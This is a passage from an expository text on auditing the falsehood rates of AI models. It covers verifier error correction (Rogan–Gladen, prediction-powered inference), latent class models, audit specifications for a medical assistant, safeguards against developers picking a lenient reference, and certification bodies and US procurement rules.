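CoVer's later checks might still catch the mistake. But at this stage the verdict depends on which of two reasonable-looking sets of weights is used, and even the stricter set fails once a second blog copies the press release. Counting copies as one source would help more than adjusting the weights.

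Zhang and colleagues tuned their weights, which requires examples whose answers someone has already decided. Part of their test data comes from Community Notes, the system through which users of the social network X add corrections to posts. A post counts as refuted in this dataset if users rated a critical note as helpful. The users' ratings therefore determine what counts as true, and a method does well on this data by matching those ratings.

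Evaluators need not avoid weighting sources, since majority voting and allowlists also weight them. Majority voting gives every source the same weight, so Mehr News Agency counts as much as the BBC. Altuncu and colleagues criticize majority votes among fact-checkers for this equal treatment, which ignores differences in expertise, political bias and thoroughness. An allowlist gives each source a weight of either 0 or 1.

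Weights solve the problem when one source is unreliable and its record on other subjects shows this. A news agency that often publishes false stories deserves less trust on any subject. Weights help little with outdated pages, which may come from excellent sources, and not at all when sources define a term differently. In a dispute between governments, setting the weights means deciding which government to believe, so giving British sources 0.9 and Argentine sources 0.4 doesn't establish who owns the Falklands.

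An auditor who uses weights should fix and publish them before seeing any answers, then rescore the claims with weights that critics propose. If the rate for the 100 claims above stays between 10% and 12% under every set of weights, the choice of weights hardly matters. If it ranges from 6% to 19%, the certificate should give that whole range.

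## Measuring and correcting the errors of the reference

All the references discussed so far contain mistakes, and verifiers add their own. An auditor who knows how often these mistakes occur can often adjust the measured falsehood rate to get a better estimate. Similarly, epidemiologists can estimate how common a disease is from a screening test that misses some infections and flags some uninfected people, as long as they know how often each error occurs.

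### Sensitivity and specificity

To apply this to claims, we can treat everything between the model's answer and the final label (the reference, the search, the verifier and the scoring rules) as a single test that either flags a claim as false or passes it. Its *sensitivity* is the share of false claims it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of true claims it passes. If unresolved claims count as false, the test flags those too, so large gaps in the reference will give the test a low specificity.

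To measure the two shares, the auditor draws a random sample of the claims and has people check them with more time and better evidence than the test had. These people shouldn't see the verifier's labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checks whether the titles that language models recommend are in a given catalogue. It reports that its labelling form showed people the automatic verdict, which nudged them towards agreeing with it.

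Papers about model verifiers often swap the two terms because they treat a correct answer as the "positive" result. For example, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) defines sensitivity as the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts. Anyone who uses such a paper's numbers in the formulas below has to swap the two values first.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

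Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims, of which 30 (3%) are false. A test with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98 flags 27 of the 30 false claims and about 19 of the 970 true ones. The observed falsehood rate is therefore 4.6%, about one and a half times the true rate, although the test labelled nearly 98% of the claims correctly.

In general, the flagged claims consist of the false claims that the test catches and the true claims that it wrongly flags:

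observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

observed rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical screening in 1978. In the example, the correction gives (0.0464 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0264 / 0.88, or 3%.

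Lee and colleagues show that an uncorrected score can be too high or too low. When few claims are false, false alarms outnumber missed errors and the observed error rate is too high. When many are false, it is too low. For the test above, the two kinds of mistake cancel out at a true error rate of 16.7%. A model that is wrong 30% of the time would score 28.4%, so the uncorrected scores make the bad model look slightly better than it is and the good one considerably worse.

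For an accurate model, the result depends mostly on specificity. This table shows what happens to the observed 4.6% if the auditor's estimates of the error rates are slightly off:

| Sensitivity used | Specificity used | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.98 | 3.0% |
| 0.80 | 0.98 | 3.4% |
| 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.9% |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 4.1% |

A ten-point error in the sensitivity estimate matters less than a one-point error in the specificity estimate. But estimating a specificity of 0.98 to within one point requires about 750 carefully checked true claims.

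*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports its raw and corrected rates side by side, as other evaluators should. A model judged whether pairs of peer reviewers had made the same criticism, with an estimated sensitivity of 87.1% and specificity of 96.8%. With those error rates, the correction formula turns a raw rate of 5% into about 2% but leaves a raw rate of 20% almost unchanged. In the study, too, the lowest raw rates shifted the most.

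The formula can also return impossible values. If the observed rate is lower than the false alarm rate (1 − specificity), the corrected rate is negative. This happened in the study of recommended titles, which estimated the error rates separately for each catalogue. For the film catalogue, one of the two error rates was estimated from only three labelled titles, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. The researchers sensibly kept the raw rates as their main result.

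Correcting for a test's sensitivity only rescales the alarms the test raises, so it can't recover defects when there are no alarms. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automatic check on AI agents that handle customers' transactions. In one batch, the check raised no alarms, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, and the correction recovered none of them. The paper describes its other corrected figures as good only to an order of magnitude, because it measured sensitivity per type of failure but estimated a rate per turn of conversation. Likewise, a sensitivity measured on whole answers can't correct a rate per claim.

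### Correcting each topic separately

Specificity usually varies by topic, because the reference has more gaps on some topics than on others. Suppose a model is wrong on 3% of claims and sensitivity is 0.90 on every topic, but specificity is 0.98 on well-documented topics and 0.70 on poorly documented ones.

An auditor measures the error rates on a sample in which 80% of the claims concern well-documented topics. The pooled specificity is 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.924. The next rows show what the auditor gets by using this figure for different mixes of topics:

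| | 80/20 mix | 50/50 mix | Only well-documented | Only poorly documented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Observed rate | 10.1% | 18.2% | 4.6% | 31.8% |
| Corrected with the pooled specificity | 3.0% | 12.9% | −3.6% | 29.4% |
| Corrected by topic | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |

The pooled correction works perfectly for the mix on which the auditor measured it. If users then ask about more obscure topics and the mix becomes 50/50, the corrected rate rises to 12.9%, although the model is as accurate as before. A developer could use the same flaw to get a better rate by steering its product towards well-documented topics.

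The auditor therefore has to correct each topic with its own error rates, then average the results, weighting each topic by its share of the claims. This requires a carefully labeled sample for every topic, and the correction is still imprecise for poorly documented ones. Estimating the specificity of 0.70 from about 200 true claims leaves the corrected rate uncertain by about 10 points in either direction. Careful labels for 200 claims would alone give the rate to within about 2.4 points. On such topics the auditor would do better to ignore the verifier and publish the rate from the careful labels.

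A grader's error rates can also differ between the models under test. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two language models grade the answers of two smaller ones, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to questions from MMLU-Pro, a public exam-style benchmark. Fiedler measured each grader's quality as sensitivity + specificity − 1, the denominator of the correction. This value is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags right and wrong answers equally often. In biology, the grader Mistral Large scored 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's.

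Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen in biology, but the grader's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same pair of error rates moved the estimate further from the truth, putting Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points behind. Using separate error rates for each model gave an interval that included the true difference, but it ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, too wide to show which model was more accurate.

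The shared correction was also misleading on the maths results, even though the grader's quality didn't differ clearly between the models. The models were almost equally accurate, but the correction still put Gemma 9 points behind. Fiedler therefore recommends publishing the grader's error rates for each model, with their uncertainty, and weakening the claim when those rates look bad instead of looking for a more favourable formula.

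### Combining many cheap labels with a few careful ones

*Prediction-powered inference* corrects a rate without estimating sensitivity or specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed it, in a paper of the same name, for scientists who have many machine predictions but few real measurements, for instance of protein structures. An auditor with many verifier labels but few careful ones is in the same position.

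The method has three steps:

1. Compute the share of claims that the verifier flags in the large set.
2. In the small, carefully checked sample, compute how far the verifier's rate is above or below the careful rate.
3. Subtract that difference from the first number.

Suppose the careful sample has 500 claims:

| | Verifier flags the claim | Verifier passes the claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | 14 | 2 | 16 |
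| True | 38 | 446 | 484 |
| Total | 52 | 448 | 500 |

The verifier flags 10.4% of the sample, but only 3.2% of the claims are false, so it overstates the falsehood rate by 7.2 percentage points. If it flags 10.1% of another 10,000 claims, the corrected rate is 10.1 − 7.2 = 2.9%.

The uncertainty comes from both sets of claims. With n careful labels and N cheap ones, the 95% interval is

estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of the verifier's mistakes / n + variance of its labels / N)

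The first variance comes from scoring each carefully labeled claim +1 if the verifier wrongly flagged it, −1 if the verifier missed it, and 0 if the verifier was right. The mean score is 36/500 = 0.072 and the mean of the squares is 40/500 = 0.080, so the variance is 0.080 − 0.072² = 0.075. The variance of the verifier's labels is 0.101 × 0.899 = 0.091. The interval is therefore ±2.5 points. If the auditor used only the 500 careful labels, the variance would be 0.032 × 0.968 = 0.031 and the interval would be ±1.5 points.

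The extra 10,000 labels made the estimate worse because the verifier made 40 mistakes in a sample with only 16 false claims. Correcting for the verifier's frequent mistakes added more noise than there was in counting the model's rare errors. As a rough rule, the plain method helps only if the verifier's mistakes are rarer than the model's, so verifiers have to keep improving as models do. If the verifier had missed two false claims and raised two false alarms, instead of making 40 mistakes, the interval would have shrunk to about ±0.9 points.

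Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this by giving the cheap labels a weight, λ:

estimate = careful rate + λ × (verifier's rate in the large set − verifier's rate in the careful sample)

With λ = 1 this is the plain method, and with λ = 0 it ignores the verifier. The best value is the covariance between the careful and cheap labels, divided by (1 + n/N) times the variance of the cheap labels. Here the covariance is 14/500 − 0.032 × 0.104 = 0.025, so λ is about 0.26. These are the results of all the methods on the same data:

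| Method | Falsehood rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 500 careful labels alone | 3.2% | 1.7% to 4.7% |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 2.8% | 0% to 5.9% |
| Prediction-powered, untuned | 2.9% | 0.4% to 5.4% |
| Prediction-powered, tuned | 3.1% | 1.7% to 4.5% |

Tuning makes the 10,000 cheap labels worth about 130 extra careful ones. That saves a meaningful amount of money if a careful label costs $20, but it only slightly changes what an auditor could certify.

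The ranking in the table holds more generally. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples even the untuned method has less random error than the Rogan–Gladen correction, and that for yes/no labels the tuned method extracts as much information as any method can without further assumptions. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) found that the prediction-powered intervals contain the right value as often as their stated confidence level implies, whereas those of an earlier method for the same problem often don't.

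However, the intervals' guarantee relies on a large-sample approximation, and 16 false claims is a small sample for that. The intervals also treat claims as independent, but claims from the same answer tend to be wrong together, so an auditor should compute the uncertainty by resampling whole answers instead of single claims.

The more serious condition is that the careful sample has to come from the same population as the rest. The Rogan–Gladen correction has an advantage here, because Lee and colleagues show that it stays correct when the true rate changes, as long as the verifier's error rates don't. In the first example, the observed rate was 1.6 points above the true rate of 3%. If the next model is wrong 10% of the time, the observed rate will be 10.8%. Subtracting the old 1.6 points gives 9.2%, while Rogan–Gladen gives exactly 10%. But the biology results show how easily the verifier's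 error rates change from one model to the next, so this advantage is mainly theoretical until someone has checked those rates on the new model. Collecting new careful labels for each audit is safer.

The tuned method was also the least inaccurate in Fiedler's biology comparison. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 15 points, three times the true gap.

Sometimes an auditor should skip the verifier. Lee and colleagues tested seven language models as judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. None was accurate enough for the Rogan–Gladen correction to beat simply counting the same number of human votes. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, even the small GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough for the correction to do better.

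### An audit of the verifier

Few published factuality scores come with the careful labels that these methods need, but Amatya and colleagues collected some when they compared training methods. Two of the researchers independently labelled 300 claims, 50 from the untrained Llama model and 50 from each of the five trained versions. They saw each claim in context, along with up to ten web search results, but not the verifier's label.

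The two annotators agreed with each other on 78% of the claims that both had labelled for web support, which gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.50. They also judged that 24 of the 300 items weren't claims. Where they agreed, they confirmed 97% of the verifier's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. The separate filter for irrelevant claims had a similar weakness. They confirmed 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed, so the drops in the scores after filtering are probably too large.

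It is tempting to put 97% and 65% into the Rogan–Gladen formula, but they are shares of the verifier's verdicts, not of the supported and unsupported claims. Converting them requires the share of claims that the verifier accepted. In the untrained model's biographies, that was 43% of all claims. If the audit's results held for 100 of those claims, the figures would be:

| | Evidence supports the claim | Evidence doesn't support it | Total |
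|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepts | 42 | 1 | 43 |
| Verifier rejects | 20 | 37 | 57 |
| Total | 62 | 38 | 100 |

The verifier's sensitivity would be 37/38, or 97%, and its specificity 42/62, or 68%. The share of unsupported claims would fall from 57% to 38%. This conversion is rough because the audit mixed six models and two kinds of question, and the confirmed shares leave out the claims the researchers disagreed on, which were probably the hardest.

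The larger limitation is that the researchers had to judge each claim by the retrieved evidence alone, without using their own knowledge or searching further. If a model claimed that Maren Holt was a nurse and the search results didn't mention it, the researchers would have confirmed the verifier's rejection, although the claim is true. The audit measures how well the verifier reads its evidence, but it can't show how many of the 38 remaining claims are true and missing from the search results. The comparison of web search with Wikipedia suggests that such gaps can be large.

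To correct for gaps in the reference as well, the people who check the sample must be free to look for better evidence. It helps if they label both whether the retrieved evidence supports each claim and whether the claim is true. The first label shows whether the verifier needs replacing, and the second shows whether the reference does.

### The careful labels are a reference too

All of these corrections treat the careful labels as the truth, but careful labellers still make mistakes, and experts often disagree. In the Llama audit, one of the two researchers had to revise some labels after a check found blanks and violations of the labelling rules.

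Suppose 3% of claims are false, and the careful checkers catch all of them but also wrongly mark 1% of the true claims as false. They will then mark about 4% of all claims as false, and every method above will correct the verifier's rate towards 4% instead of the true 3%. A larger sample will narrow the interval around 4% but won't remove this error.

An even more careful group could check the careful labels, but that group could also make mistakes, so the auditor has to stop somewhere. The auditor can then state how many of the careful labels might be wrong and report the resulting range. If at most five of the 500 labels above are wrong, the sample contains between 11 and 21 false claims, or 2.2% to 4.2%, before accounting for sampling error. A second team could relabel part of the sample using primary records to check whether five is a reasonable limit.

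### Estimating error rates without a trusted reference

Medical and veterinary researchers often have several imperfect tests but no trusted one. They use *latent class models*, which treat the patient's true condition as a hidden variable and estimate it from the pattern of test results. The same method could in principle estimate the error rates of several references.

Suppose three references each flag or pass every claim. There are eight possible patterns, from "all three pass" to "all three flag". Because the eight shares add up to 100%, the data provide seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns: the true falsehood rate, three sensitivities and three specificities. The model assumes that the references make their mistakes independently once we know whether a claim is true, so that, for example,

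share flagged by all three = true rate × (product of the three sensitivities) + (1 − true rate) × (product of the three false alarm rates)

Each of the eight patterns gives an equation like this one, and together they determine the seven unknowns without any hand-labeled claims. Two references would not be enough, because they would give only three independent equations for five unknowns.

The method depends entirely on that independence. Consider 1,000 claims, of which 100 are false. The references are an encyclopedia, a website that copies the encyclopedia, and an independent newspaper archive. All three have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. The website copies everything, including the mistakes, so the results look like this:

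| | Newspaper flags | Newspaper passes |
|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia and website flag | 66 | 59 |
| Encyclopedia and website pass | 59 | 816 |

The model sees two references that never disagree. If their errors were independent, that could only happen if neither made any errors, so the model concludes that both are perfect:

| | Reality | Latent class estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Falsehood rate | 10% | 12.5% |
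| Sensitivity of the encyclopedia and the website | 80% | 100% |
| Specificity of the encyclopedia and the website | 95% | 100% |
| Sensitivity of the newspaper archive | 80% | 53% |
| Specificity of the newspaper archive | 95% | 93% |

The wrong estimates attribute every disagreement to errors in the newspaper, which is the only independent check on the encyclopedia. They also reproduce the observed counts perfectly, so the auditor could not tell from the data that they are wrong.

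The independence assumption can fail even when no reference copies another. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* notes that medical tests are often dependent because they measure the same biomarker or because they all miss mild cases. Claims about an obscure village are like mild cases, because they are hard for every reference. The verifier can also cause dependence. If the same language model reads all three references and misunderstands the claim, it will probably mislabel it each time. Three medical textbooks from 1985 would also have agreed about stomach ulcers because they all reflected the same mistaken consensus.

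Statisticians can add terms for the dependence, but these can leave more unknowns than the data can determine, so that there is no unique answer. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021) explain this problem in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* and present an algorithm to limit the number of terms. *An intercomparison study of ELISAs* applied this approach to six tests for a pig virus, all of which work in a similar way. More references help, since four provide 15 independent numbers for nine basic unknowns, which leaves room for some of the possible dependencies but not all.

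The analyst then has to know which references depend on each other. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* (Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues, 2023) notes that researchers can't always tell whether dependence exists. *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated data to evaluate models for cases in which the pattern of dependence is unknown.

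Web references often copy each other, so their errors are far more correlated than those of blood tests, and an auditor shouldn't certify a rate that rests on a latent class model alone. The model is more useful for finding what to investigate. If it rates a reference as nearly perfect, the auditor should check what that reference got wrong in the careful sample and whether another reference made the same odd mistake. Two websites that both give the Chicago River's length as 1.6 miles, as Wikidata once did, almost certainly share a source and should count as one reference.

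## Writing down the reference and deciding who chooses it

None of these corrections helps readers who don't know which reference the auditor used. The auditor should therefore write a specification before scoring any answers, detailed enough for a second team to repeat the audit without asking questions. Few published tests specify that much. Niwa and colleagues compared their Japanese benchmark with fourteen others and found that none of those recorded a reference date for its labels.

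### A specification for a medical assistant

Suppose a company sells an AI assistant that answers health questions from patients in England, and an auditor has agreed to certify its falsehood rate. The specification could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target | Factuality. If the assistant attributes a claim to a document, the document must also contain it. |
| Questions | 1,000 questions, which the auditor draws at random from those that patients asked in September 2026 |
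| Sources, in order of precedence | 1. Approved UK product information, for doses, side effects and interactions<br>2. Guidelines from NICE, the body that issues clinical guidance for England, for recommended care<br>3. Cochrane reviews, which pool the results of trials, for whether a treatment works<br>4. The NHS website, for everything else |
| Version and reference date | The text in force on 1 October 2026. The auditor saves a copy of every page. |
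| Unresolved claims | Counted separately. A doctor researches a random 100 of them. |
| Contested claims | A claim is contested if a newer source contradicts one that ranks above it. The auditor counts these claims separately. |
| Verifier | One named version of a model, with its instructions. Two doctors independently label 500 claims to measure its errors in each topic group. |
| Topic groups | Common conditions and medicines; rare diseases |
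| Appeals | The developer has 30 days to submit evidence published before the reference date. Doctors who don't know which model made the claim decide, and they also review a random sample of passed claims. |
| Revisions | The certificate covers one version of the assistant for one year. If an appeal changes the rate, the auditor publishes the old and new figures together. |

The order of precedence has to depend on the type of claim. If product information outranked the guidelines for every type of claim, the verifier could reject a correct claim about an accepted but unapproved use of a drug.

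A medical specification should probably also record how much each claim matters. Niwa and colleagues label every claim by whether it directly answers the question. One answer in their benchmark wrongly stated that calling an ambulance in Japan normally costs money, then gave the number to call. A plain rate per claim weights both statements equally, although the first could stop someone from calling. All six verifiers in the study were also less accurate on claims that directly answered the question, so overall accuracy can overstate how well a verifier handles the claims that matter most.

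### Two sentences about the same audit

Suppose the audit gives these results, after correction for the verifier's errors:

| | Common conditions and medicines | Rare diseases | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 7,190 | 1,140 | 8,330 |
| Contradicted | 90 | 80 | 170 |
| Unresolved | 660 | 740 | 1,400 |
| Contested | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |

The developer's marketing department would like the certificate to read:

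> This assistant is 98% truthful.

The arithmetic is correct, because 8,330 is 98% of the 8,500 claims that the sources settled. But the sentence leaves out the other 1,500 claims, and a patient will probably take it to mean that 98 answers in 100 are right. With ten claims per answer, the 170 contradicted claims could each be in a different answer, so as many as 170 of the 1,000 answers (17%) could contain an error.

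An accurate version is longer:

> The sources in the published specification, as they stood on 1 October, supported 83.3% of the claims in 1,000 answers to questions that patients in England asked in September 2026. They contradicted 1.7% of the claims and left 15% unresolved or contested. For rare diseases, they contradicted 4% and left 39% unresolved or contested.

The certificate should also include what the doctor found. If 10 of the 100 unresolved claims were false and 20 remained unsettled, then between 3.1% and 5.9% of all claims were false, leaving aside sampling error and contested claims. That is higher than the 2% implied by the "98% truthful" sentence.

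An honest statement can also be short enough for an app's download page, where a developer could fairly object that nobody will read 50 words. For example, the page could say, "Checked against NHS, NICE and other listed sources: 1.7% of statements contradicted, 15% not settled."

### Choosing the reference after seeing the results

If the developer sees the table before anyone has fixed the rules, it can choose which result to report. Counting only contradicted claims as false gives 1.7%, and adding the unresolved and contested ones gives 16.7%. The developer can also change the result by choosing different sources. For example, the two training methods beat the untrained Llama model only when Wikipedia was the reference.

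This can happen without anyone lying, because each choice may be defensible by itself. Picking the lowest result lowers the reported rate even when the references are equally strict. Suppose the true rate is 3%, and a developer tries five references that are right on average, with independent random errors and a standard error of about half a percentage point each. The lowest result will be about 2.4% on average.

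The first safeguard is to fix the choice of reference in advance. The auditor can deposit a dated copy of the specification with a third party, much as medical researchers register a trial's main outcome before they collect results. The third party has to keep a public list of every audit that begins, including abandoned ones. Otherwise, a developer could register ten specifications and publish only the best result.

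A developer can still register a lenient reference, and may know from internal tests which one is lenient. The auditor should therefore report the rate under at least two references, and someone other than the developer should choose the second. For the medical assistant, the second could be a panel of doctors who may consult any evidence. If the listed sources contradict 1.7% of the claims and the panel finds 2% false, the choice of reference hardly matters, but if the panel finds 6% false, readers need to know how much the rate depends on the reference.

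The third safeguard is a reserve sample, a second set of questions that nobody scores until the rules are final. Suppose the developer reads the 170 contradicted claims and proposes exceptions, such as accepting doses that are slightly off because of rounding. The exceptions remove 60 of the 170, and the contradiction rate falls to 1.1%. The auditor then applies the same rules to 10,000 reserve claims, where they remove only 20 of 170 contradictions, for a rate of 1.5%. Most of the improvement on the first sample came from fitting the rules to it.

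The reserve has to be large to show this. With 2,000 claims, the 95% interval around 1.5% would run from about 1.0% to 2.0%, which includes the developer's 1.1%. A reserve also can't reveal that a reference is lenient, because the reference will be equally lenient on the new claims. The auditor needs all three safeguards, and should keep the questions secret even though the source list is public.

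### Who should choose

The developer knows its product best, but it shouldn't choose the reference alone because it has the most to gain from a low error rate. An independent auditor can also have a conflict of interest, because the developer usually pays the auditor and can hire a more accommodating one next year. Credit rating agencies had the same conflict when they rated mortgage bonds before the 2008 financial crisis.

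A professional association, such as a medical college, knows which guidelines are out of date, but its members may have written those guidelines or may compete with the assistant for patients. Governments already choose the reference in some narrow areas. For example, a regulator approves the text of a drug's product information. That works well for claims about doses, but a government is a bad choice for judging claims about its own record.

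Users could also choose for themselves. Boonsanong, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *FACTS & EVIDENCE*, present a tool that lets them. It searches the web for each claim in a text, and a language model sorts the pages into seven types, including news, blogs, scientific or medical articles, and government websites. Users can exclude a type or a single page, and the tool then recalculates its score:

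credibility score = pieces of evidence that support the claims / all pieces of evidence

Boonsanong and colleagues give the example of a user who checks a text about healthcare and excludes blogs and social media. If four blogs support the claim that a herbal tea cures kidney infections and two medical articles don't, the claim scores 67%, which the tool displays in green as high credibility. The score would fall to 0% if the user excluded the blogs, and rise to 100% if the user excluded the articles instead.

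The tool therefore helps someone who wants to confirm a belief as much as it helps a careful user. It also found errors more accurately when it used more pieces of evidence, so a user who excludes most of them may make it less reliable. If every user has a different score, nobody can use the scores to compare two products. But an auditor could borrow the idea by publishing the verdict for each claim under each source, so that critics can recalculate the certified rate without the sources they distrust.

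For the medical assistant, it is probably best to split the decision. Medical bodies would propose the sources, an auditor the developer can't dismiss would write the specification, and users would get the data they need to try alternatives.

### Proposals for bodies that judge AI statements

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), written before chatbots were in wide use, proposes two kinds of institution. A certification body would test a system before release, and an adjudication body would judge individual statements that people challenge afterwards. Either could be a new organisation, a department of a technology company, an existing standards body, or a decentralised project like Wikipedia.

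The bodies would look for "negligent falsehoods", statements that an AI system should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. Evaluators may use everything known, including facts that came to light later, to decide whether a statement is likely to be false. To decide whether it was negligent, they consider only the information the system could have had, perhaps by comparing the statement with what similar systems state in the same situation. An AI salesman's claim that a hat blocks nearly all ultraviolet light, when it blocks only one kind, is negligent if most other sales systems would have got this right.

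A standard that doesn't count mistakes most systems make is fairer to developers than a plain falsehood rate, but it gives users less information.

To keep costs down, Evans and colleagues suggest several levels of investigation. Software would predict what a thorough investigation would conclude. Actual thorough investigations, with expert panels or juries of ordinary people, would be rare. Many verdicts would be provisional, and evaluators would keep re-examining them.

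Their main worry is capture, in which a political or commercial interest gains control of the body that decides what is true. On a politicised subject, they say, someone could appoint sympathetic judges whose verdicts become precedents. Later judges, including AI systems the body has already certified as truthful, would rely on those precedents, so the original bias could persist for a long time.

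Evans and colleagues therefore want verdicts to rest on evidence instead of precedent. They would also let AI systems express almost any opinion with suitable caveats. A system could say that the Earth is flat, for example, if it added that nearly all scientists disagree. They would see a rule that bans an opinion regardless of caveats as a warning sign. They lean towards having several evaluation bodies, at least at first, so that no single actor controls them all, but they acknowledge that having more bodies makes it more likely that one will be captured.

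Critics have replied that these bodies will probably be captured. Control over what AI systems may state is valuable, so the critics expect it to go to whoever has the most power. On this view, having more bodies improves the odds that at least one stays independent. They also doubt that caveats will prevent disputes, since people disagree about which questions are controversial.

Another objection applies even without capture. If nearly everyone believes something false and finds the truth upsetting, a company whose AI contradicts them will face a public outcry, and evaluators who share the belief won't defend the company. Some critics would call a certified system "credible" instead of "truthful", because a certifying body can only measure agreement with its own procedure.

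Defenders answer that people should judge these bodies by their whole record and against the alternatives, rather than by their worst verdicts. Most questions people ask aren't controversial, and AI systems still get some of those wrong. This is a good argument for certifying the medical assistant's claims about doses, but a much weaker one for certifying claims about elections, where a few biased verdicts could matter more than thousands of correct ones. The critics are right about the name, and changing it has no downside.

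Publishing the specification makes capture easier to detect, though it won't prevent it. If a new board removes a source from the list, anyone with the saved answers can rescore them with that source restored and show how the rate changes.

### What governments have required

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which covers language models that US federal agencies buy. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) gives agencies the White House budget office's instructions for applying the order. The order has two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The first requires models to be "truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis", to prioritise "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and to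 acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

The definition doesn't specify a reference. One agency could check a model against Wikipedia and another against Grokipedia, and both would comply. In practice, agencies mostly collect documents. They must ask the seller for its acceptable use policy, summary documents about the model, user guides, and a way for users to report bad outputs. They may also ask for the seller's benchmark scores for accuracy, but an agency that relies on those scores lets the developer choose the reference.

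The order remains in force. Vought's memo has applied to new contracts since 11 December 2025 and lapses after two years unless the budget office extends it. Agencies have put the principles into practice differently:

- An acquisition letter from the Department of Energy (2026) describes both principles as ones that agencies must enforce when they buy language models.
- The Defense Department's guidance gives contractors 15 business days to respond to a written notice about an output that may break the rules, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*.
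- The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, issued its own contract clause on 28 September 2026. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) explains that the clause replaces the principles with a duty to make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity. It takes effect on 19 October.

Under the GSA clause, a false answer is apparently not a breach if the contractor made a reasonable effort to prevent it. But FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the government may run automated tests for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors determined by the Government". The government may also suspend use of the model at any time.

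Rules elsewhere are similarly general. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and requires their makers to declare the accuracy metrics they used. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to take steps to make outputs more accurate and reliable. Neither specifies what evidence answers should be checked against.

The case for the US approach is that any buyer may set conditions for what it buys, and the memo doesn't regulate what companies sell to anyone else. Leaving the reference open also makes some sense, because agencies use language models for different jobs. The memo's example is a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents, for which truth-seeking matters more than neutrality. The duty to acknowledge uncertainty also resembles what Evans and colleagues recommend for disputed questions.

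Critics worry about who will interpret the words. In FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’*, Quinn Anex-Ries of the digital rights group Center for Democracy & Technology warns that an administration with a political agenda could read even the softened GSA duty broadly. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, also a digital rights group, objects that "ideological content" means different things to different people. Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement law, welcomed the removal of most references to "unbiased AI principles" but considers the underlying requirement technically and contractually unworkable.

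The critics have the better argument on truthfulness. Contractors can't prepare for a test without knowing its reference, and it's impossible for outsiders to tell whether a model failed because its answers were wrong or only because they were unwelcome. The GSA could address much of this criticism by publishing a specification for its automated tests before running them, as an auditor should.
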